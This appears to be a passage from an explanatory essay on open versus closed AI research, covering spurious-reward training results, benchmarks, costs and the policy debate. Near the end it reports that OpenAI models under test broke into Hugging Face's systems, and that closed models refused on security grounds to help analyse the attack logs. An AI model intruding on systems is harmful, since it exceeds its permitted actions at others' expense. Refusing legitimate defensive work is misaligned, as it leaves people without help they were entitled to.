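| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

Rewarding Qwen's answers at random produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct ones. The same team then tried the reward rules on other models. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 stayed roughly flat under the spurious rewards and improved substantially only when correct answers were rewarded. Meta's Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards. Many researchers had been testing new training methods on Qwen alone, so some of the advances they reported may have had little to do with the methods.

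The training algorithm makes the result look impossible at first. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ of 0 or 1. The algorithm then calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

and makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If a coin decides the rewards, A averages zero for every kind of answer, so training should push the model in no particular direction.

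Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far one update can raise the probability of a token. The limit is proportional, so if it is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Behaviours that are already likely therefore have more room to grow, even when the rewards carry no information. With clipping switched off, the improvement varied by chance from run to run.

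Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a strong habit of writing Python code while working on a problem, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training, and those answers were right about twice as often as the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6 per cent. Simply making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, while the same change slightly lowered OLMo 2's. Shao and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data included many worked solutions containing code, but they could not check because Alibaba had not published the data.

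Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen's training data had included the test. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On a newer test it completed none. They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data, and on these only correct rewards brought steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that spurious training switches Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The completion test needed no access to Alibaba's training data, so outsiders can find strong signs of contamination this way, at least where a model has memorised the wording.

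Ai2 used the effect to check its own work. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained an Olmo 3 base model with random rewards. None of the benchmarks they tracked improved, which they took as evidence that their filtering had worked. The check covered only one training set-up and its benchmarks, and the ZebraLogic questions were in a different Olmo 3 dataset.

Later experiments have weakened both explanations. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that the clipping effect is too small for a model to learn anything from it alone. They also obtained gains from random rewards in Llama and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They argue that random rewards harm a stronger model less because it writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded.

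OLMo 2's checkpoints allowed a test that the Qwen weights could not. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied correct and random rewards to checkpoints from different points in the model's training, using newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of the main training stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Ai2 then trained the model on a curated mix with more mathematics. After only 5 billion tokens of this mix, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs accounted for most of the gain. At other checkpoints in the same stage, the average effect of random rewards was as low as a loss of 11.8 points.

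Memorised test questions cannot explain gains on newly generated problems. Mao and colleagues also gave the checkpoints from before and after the switch identical answers and identical random rewards to train on, and the later checkpoint still gained more. Chen and colleagues' account does not explain this result, because both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance. The original contrast between Qwen and OLMo therefore holds for the finished OLMo 2 models that Shao and colleagues tested, but not for every stage of OLMo's training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

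### Scores and costs

The first OLMo performed slightly worse than other open-weight models of its time. Groeneveld and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 69.3 on eight common-sense and science tests, against 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size and 63.0 for a similar-sized Pythia. In March 2025 Ai2 announced a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 as the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper closed models, on a set of academic tests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the OLMo 2 assistants as comparable to leading open-weight models, but they were far behind in mathematics. In Ai2's later tests, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 49.2 per cent on MATH, against 80.2 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size.

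Olmo 3, released in late 2025, closed most of that gap by adding a reasoning model. The figures below, in per cent, come from Ai2, whose comparison doesn't include any closed models.

| Test | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B (open-weight) | K2-V2 70B (fully open) | Apertus 70B (fully open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.9 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 0.1 |
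| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10.6 | 83.3 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 9.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 70.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.4 | 57.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 27.9 |

Olmo 3.1 scored higher than Qwen 3 in competition mathematics and lower in programming and science, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its base model looks weaker. Qwen 2.5, an older model of the same size, beat it on all four tests that Ai2 set aside until after release.

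Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 GPUs at $2 per GPU-hour. Its main training stage took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × parameters × tokens), more than three times GPT-3's total. The cost excludes salaries, most of the experiments that produced the recipe, and a further 21 days on 224 GPUs for version 3.1, which would add about $226,000 at the same rate.

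Other groups also publish everything. On Ai2's tests for base models, Stanford's 32-billion-parameter Marin scored 49.3 in mathematics and 30.8 in programming, compared with 61.9 and 39.7 for Olmo 3. Marin was slightly ahead at answering general questions. Apertus, a Swiss project, was behind Olmo 3 on all three, though it aims for legal compliance and a wide range of languages, which those tests do not measure. LLM360's K2-V2 is Olmo 3's closest rival. An updated version from January 2026 scored 72.9 in mathematics, well above Olmo 3, but it has more than twice as many parameters.

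In 2026 Ai2 turned to small models. The largest Olmicro model averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests, about the same as the 56.7 of SmolLM3, an open model that is slightly larger and was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Despite this efficiency, a model of that size does not compete with the closed labs' best.

### Where the approach is fragile

Publishing a corpus creates legal exposure. An author who suspects a closed lab of training on a book has to force the lab to reveal its data, whereas anyone can search Dolma. Ai2 chose sources that the public can read, but permission to read a page does not necessarily include permission to copy and redistribute it. Olmo 3's corpus added a large collection of academic PDFs, to which publishers often hold rights. Ai2 lists the reuse of human-written text among the problems that outsiders have uncovered by using its materials. BigScience faced the same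 difficulty with BLOOM and could distribute fewer than half of its datasets.

Ai2 also depends on grants. The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia have committed $152 million to its open models. The computing bill for Olmo 3 would be less than 2 per cent of that, so a single training run is affordable, but the staff who know how to design one are harder to replace. In 2026 at least ten people left Ai2 for Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Others can continue the work from the team's published code and records, which is rarely possible when a team leaves a closed lab, but someone still has to fund and lead the next run.

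By June 2026, some people doubted that Ai2 would train any more large models from scratch. In *Who gets to understand AI?*, published that July, Ai2 reaffirmed its commitment to fully open releases but did not announce another large language model. Olmicro followed in November, the first of four releases planned for one week. The others were to cover agents for research and web browsing, and a model that works with images as well as text. Ai2 trained Olmicro from scratch, but the largest Olmicro model is about a twelfth the size of the largest Olmo 3.

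## The arguments against closed research and the replies

The replicators lacked money and hardware more than information, so publication by the closed labs would not have solved their main problem. Their supporters still object that the labs built on other people's published work and then stopped contributing. They also argue that secrecy hinders safety research, buys little time, and leaves a few companies in control of the technology.

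### Building on published research

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued for open research before the science committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2023. According to VentureBeat, he credited recent progress in AI to open science and open-source software, and named five American-made tools, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, which developers use to build and train models. Without them, he said, the US "might not be the leading country for AI". In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, he also cited the transformer as an example. Google had published this design, which is behind ChatGPT.

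The history supports Delangue. OpenAI built GPT-3 and GPT-4 on Google's design, and then told outsiders much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. It has still contributed since then, by releasing the weights of two models called gpt-oss. But people who use the ideas in a scientific paper are not obliged to publish their own, and Delangue does not claim that they are. He told Turing Post that it was "totally fine" for a company to stay closed. He objects when companies say they do it for safety, which he thinks is seldom the real reason.

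Delangue appeals to companies' self-interest. He argues that a company that publishes a paper, part of a dataset or a small model will find it easier to hire good people and will gain credibility, and that it can still keep its best model private. He makes a similar case to the country as a whole. Zuhair reports in *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry* that Delangue urged American AI companies to share the science behind their models after Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, released an open model with 560 billion parameters. Labs that publish can learn from one another's discoveries and failed experiments instead of each paying to repeat them.

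The reply is that somebody has to pay for the discoveries. Zuhair points out that American labs have invested enormous sums and earn the money back from subscriptions and paid access, so they need something their competitors lack. If a lab publishes a training method, its rivals can use it without paying for the research and charge less, which leaves the lab with less to spend on its next model. Google's experience with the transformer fits this account rather well, since the United States gained from the publication but a competitor used it to build ChatGPT.

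Hugging Face (2025) told the US government that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value for the companies using them. That estimate comes from research on open-source software, which is a poor guide to AI models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, explains that programmers who contribute to open-source software mostly give their own time, but training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, which someone has to pay for. Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell University, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind.

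It is uncertain how much a lab would lose by publishing more. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's published settings saved a replicator about 8 per cent of the computing cost, which suggests that OpenAI gave away little by disclosing them. But labs now spend far more on research, and a method that a rival could copy in a week may have cost a great deal to find.

### Safety research from outside

In *Why Release a Large Language Model?* (2021), EleutherAI defended its plan to publish a model like GPT-3 mainly on safety grounds. The volunteers thought the first AI powerful enough to transform society might be little more than a larger version of existing models. If so, researchers could study those models to learn about its dangers in advance. They would need the weights to examine a model's internal calculations, and the model would have to be large because some abilities, such as learning a task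 from a few examples, become noticeable only at scale. EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size were not "world-endingly dangerous", because GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe.

The last step is weaker than the others. OpenAI ran GPT-3 as a service and reviewed what customers built with it, so the model's good record did not show what people would do with weights that nobody was monitoring. But GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM have since been public for years without a disaster of that kind. Researchers have also used open models, such as Pythia and OLMo, for the purposes EleutherAI had in mind.

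EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do. Its argument for release therefore covers only models that resemble something already in use. A lab that has just trained the most capable model in the world could accept the whole argument and still keep the weights private.

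Closed labs can also give selected researchers access to a model without publishing anything. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 by sharing the larger versions with selected partners before releasing them. Outsiders could then examine a model's internal calculations, as EleutherAI wanted, while the lab kept the weights from everyone else.

However, the company would still choose the evaluators and could limit what they see and report. It might withhold some of their evidence on the ground that publication would speed up other developers. A company could give that reason because it feared a dangerous race or because it wanted to protect its lead, and readers who could not see the evidence could not tell which mattered more. They would have to trust the evaluators' judgement, whereas a published result would let them check it.

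Invited evaluators also do a narrower job than outside researchers, because they examine only what a company lets them examine. When Shao and colleagues found that random rewards improved a Qwen model, several unconnected groups investigated without needing an invitation from Alibaba or Ai2, and some showed that the first explanation was incomplete. A few evaluators inside one company might give valuable early warning of a danger, but they cannot replace independent groups testing one another's explanations.

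### How much time secrecy buys

EleutherAI's second reason for releasing a model was that secrecy would not keep the technology from anyone rich enough to build it. It argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple design would work if it was made large enough. OpenAI itself had estimated its lead over replications at most at about six months. EleutherAI listed six projects by other well-funded groups as evidence that the technology was spreading. Two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, were smaller models that came before GPT-3, so they are poor evidence that anyone had caught up with it.

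Closed labs have become more secretive since then, yet open-weight models seem to be catching up. Artzi wrote in July 2026 that Chinese developers appeared to have taken a major step towards closing the gap, though he thought it was too early to know how far they had come. Delangue also thinks the gap has been shrinking, but his interviewer at Turing Post cited the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who doubts that open models will catch up soon and thinks they may never.

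The gap is hard to measure. Artzi says public benchmarks have become a very poor guide to ability, and outsiders cannot test models that labs have not released. Delangue objects to the comparison itself, because a paid service may combine several models with tools and other software. He says comparing a set of weights with such a service is like comparing an engine with a car.

Even an exact figure would not show that secrecy fails, because nobody knows how long the gap would be if closed labs published their methods. It might be a few weeks. The makers of open-weight models may also be learning from the closed labs through distillation, the technique Hugging Face used to train a small model on R1's answers. A company that sells access to a model has to let customers see its output, and a rival can train on that output without knowing how the model was built. US officials have accused Chinese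 companies of copying American models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up behind open models* (2026). Artzi notes that the evidence is disputed. Some people doubt the accusations because the timing does not fit or because distillation seems too weak to explain the results, while others have found signs of distillation.

The size of the gap between closed and open models does not show how much of the catching up is due to distillation. If distillation explains much of it, the closed labs may be keeping their methods secret successfully and losing ground because followers train on their products' outputs. The followers' progress would then depend on the leaders' spending, and Artzi describes open models in that case as "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If distillation explains little, the followers must be finding the methods for themselves, and secrecy is less effective than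 its defenders hope.

A narrowing gap is also weak evidence about open research, because Artzi and Delangue are discussing models with public weights, and few of those come with their training data.

Even the six-month delay that OpenAI once estimated may be useful. Defenders with access to the strongest closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers can download a model of similar ability. Whether they do depends on who gets access and how quickly they act.

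### Weights that nobody can recall

The risk of misuse gives the labs a reason to withhold weights even if secrecy delays others only briefly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. Supporters of open weights accept that developers lose this control but disagree with him about what to do. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers, concedes that released weights are beyond their developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

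EleutherAI answered that the worst 1 per cent of bad actors would probably cause more than 99 per cent of the damage and that nobody could stop the well-funded ones from getting the technology. Withholding a model would therefore mostly hinder people who meant no harm. EleutherAI gave no data for those proportions, and it also assumed that the most dangerous people have plenty of money. That assumption becomes less safe as models improve, because a small group that could never afford to train a model can download one.

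Delangue relies on a comparison with computer security. He says that defenders do best when they outnumber attackers and have equally good tools, and that developers repair open-source software much faster than closed software. The comparison holds for software that defenders run themselves, since they can use an open model to find its flaws and then install the repair. But it does not hold for the model itself, because a developer who discovers that a released model helps with some kind of attack can publish a safer version, but the attacker will keep the old one.

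He also points out that OpenAI once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release and that people now laugh about it. This is a fair warning against exaggeration, but GPT-2 was a weak model, and its harmlessness is little evidence that systems that can break into computers are also harmless.

In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), Delangue concluded that closed models cannot provide an effective defence and that everyone needs access to the weights. He had a practical reason, since Axios reports that commercial closed models refused on security grounds when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, and the company turned to open models that it could run itself. This is good evidence that defenders need models that will do such work. A closed lab could meet part of that need by giving vetted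 defenders a version that does not refuse, but the defenders would still depend on the lab's permission in an emergency.

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, has moved towards the case for closed research. In 2021 the group cited his writing to support the view that limiting access to language models would not protect public debate from manipulation. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a company that works on keeping advanced AI under control. That July he and his colleagues published *Conjecture: Internal Infohazard Policy*, which sets out rules for keeping some research secret because ideas that make AI more capable could do harm if they spread. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling on labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

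Leahy's change of course is more consistent with the 2021 essay than it might seem. EleutherAI had already said that it would withhold a model far beyond existing ones, and that publishing the GPT-3 paper had done more damage than releasing a copy of the model could. The second claim is a reason to withhold future papers too.

### Who controls the technology

Delangue's broadest argument against closed AI is that it concentrates power. He told Congress in 2023 that open science gives universities, non-profits and policymakers the means to "counterbalance the power of big private companies". In the Turing Post interview he said that without open models, datasets and software, only OpenAI, Anthropic and the big technology companies could develop AI. He expects these companies would take most of the profit and create too few jobs to replace the ones AI destroys.

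Hugging Face told the US government that publishers were selling data licences to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the cost of good data was approaching or passing the cost of computing for the largest models. Small open developers could not pay such prices. Publishing more research would not solve this problem, because a developer that knows which books a rival used still needs the right to copy them.

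The open side depends on large companies too. EleutherAI trained its models on hardware from Google and CoreWeave, and Ai2 lost the core of its OLMo team to Microsoft. Hugging Face is a business that offers most of its platform free and charges for extra storage and for services to large customers. It earns about $150 million a year, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). It can hope for more customers as people publish and download more open models.

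On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times that revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the deal and said that Delangue had approached him. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services. More than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. Nvidia was already the largest contributor of open models and data.

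Critics doubt that a dominant chipmaker can run a neutral platform. Huxiu reports that the technology news site The Register called on regulators to block the purchase and compared it to a carmaker buying the main fuel distributor and the main school for mechanics. Nvidia could meet the exact terms of its promise and still favour its own products, for instance by subsidising computing time on its chips or writing better instructions for them. A year earlier, Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia.

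The deal has not closed. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Huang's resignation, which Nvidia announced on 12 November, raised doubts about whether the company would keep backing open models, and that Delangue publicly restated his own commitment to them. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, and that Delangue said the upheaval had not stopped the plan.

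The open letter on open weights, which Huang co-wrote, also reflects commercial interests. Nvidia published it on 24 July 2026 with 25 organisations as its first signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and avoid early restrictions on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want the law to deal separately with unlawful copying.

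The letter doesn't commit a company to publishing its research. An open-weight model satisfies it even if the developer never reveals the training data or method, and a company that keeps its best models closed can sign without changing what it does. Neither EleutherAI nor Ai2 was among the first signatories. The letter's case for competition may well be right, but it supports releasing weights, which is much less than OLMo releases.

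Artzi thinks self-interest has made the debate shallow on all sides. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models and none of them grows large enough to design its own chips. Academics, including Artzi, need open models for their research. He agrees with supporters of open models that a variety of models could limit the concentration of power, and with supporters of closed models that it helps to have a company that victims can hold liable when a model breaks into their systems. But he thinks both camps avoid the question of who will pay for training and say too little about China, where he believes industrial policy probably supports the companies releasing the strongest open models.

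These motives do not settle whether open models spread power, since an interested party can still be right. But they show how much the answer depends on a few organisations continuing to give models away. People who have the weights can run and adapt a model without asking anyone, but to get a better one they must wait until its developer, or another with as much money, releases one.
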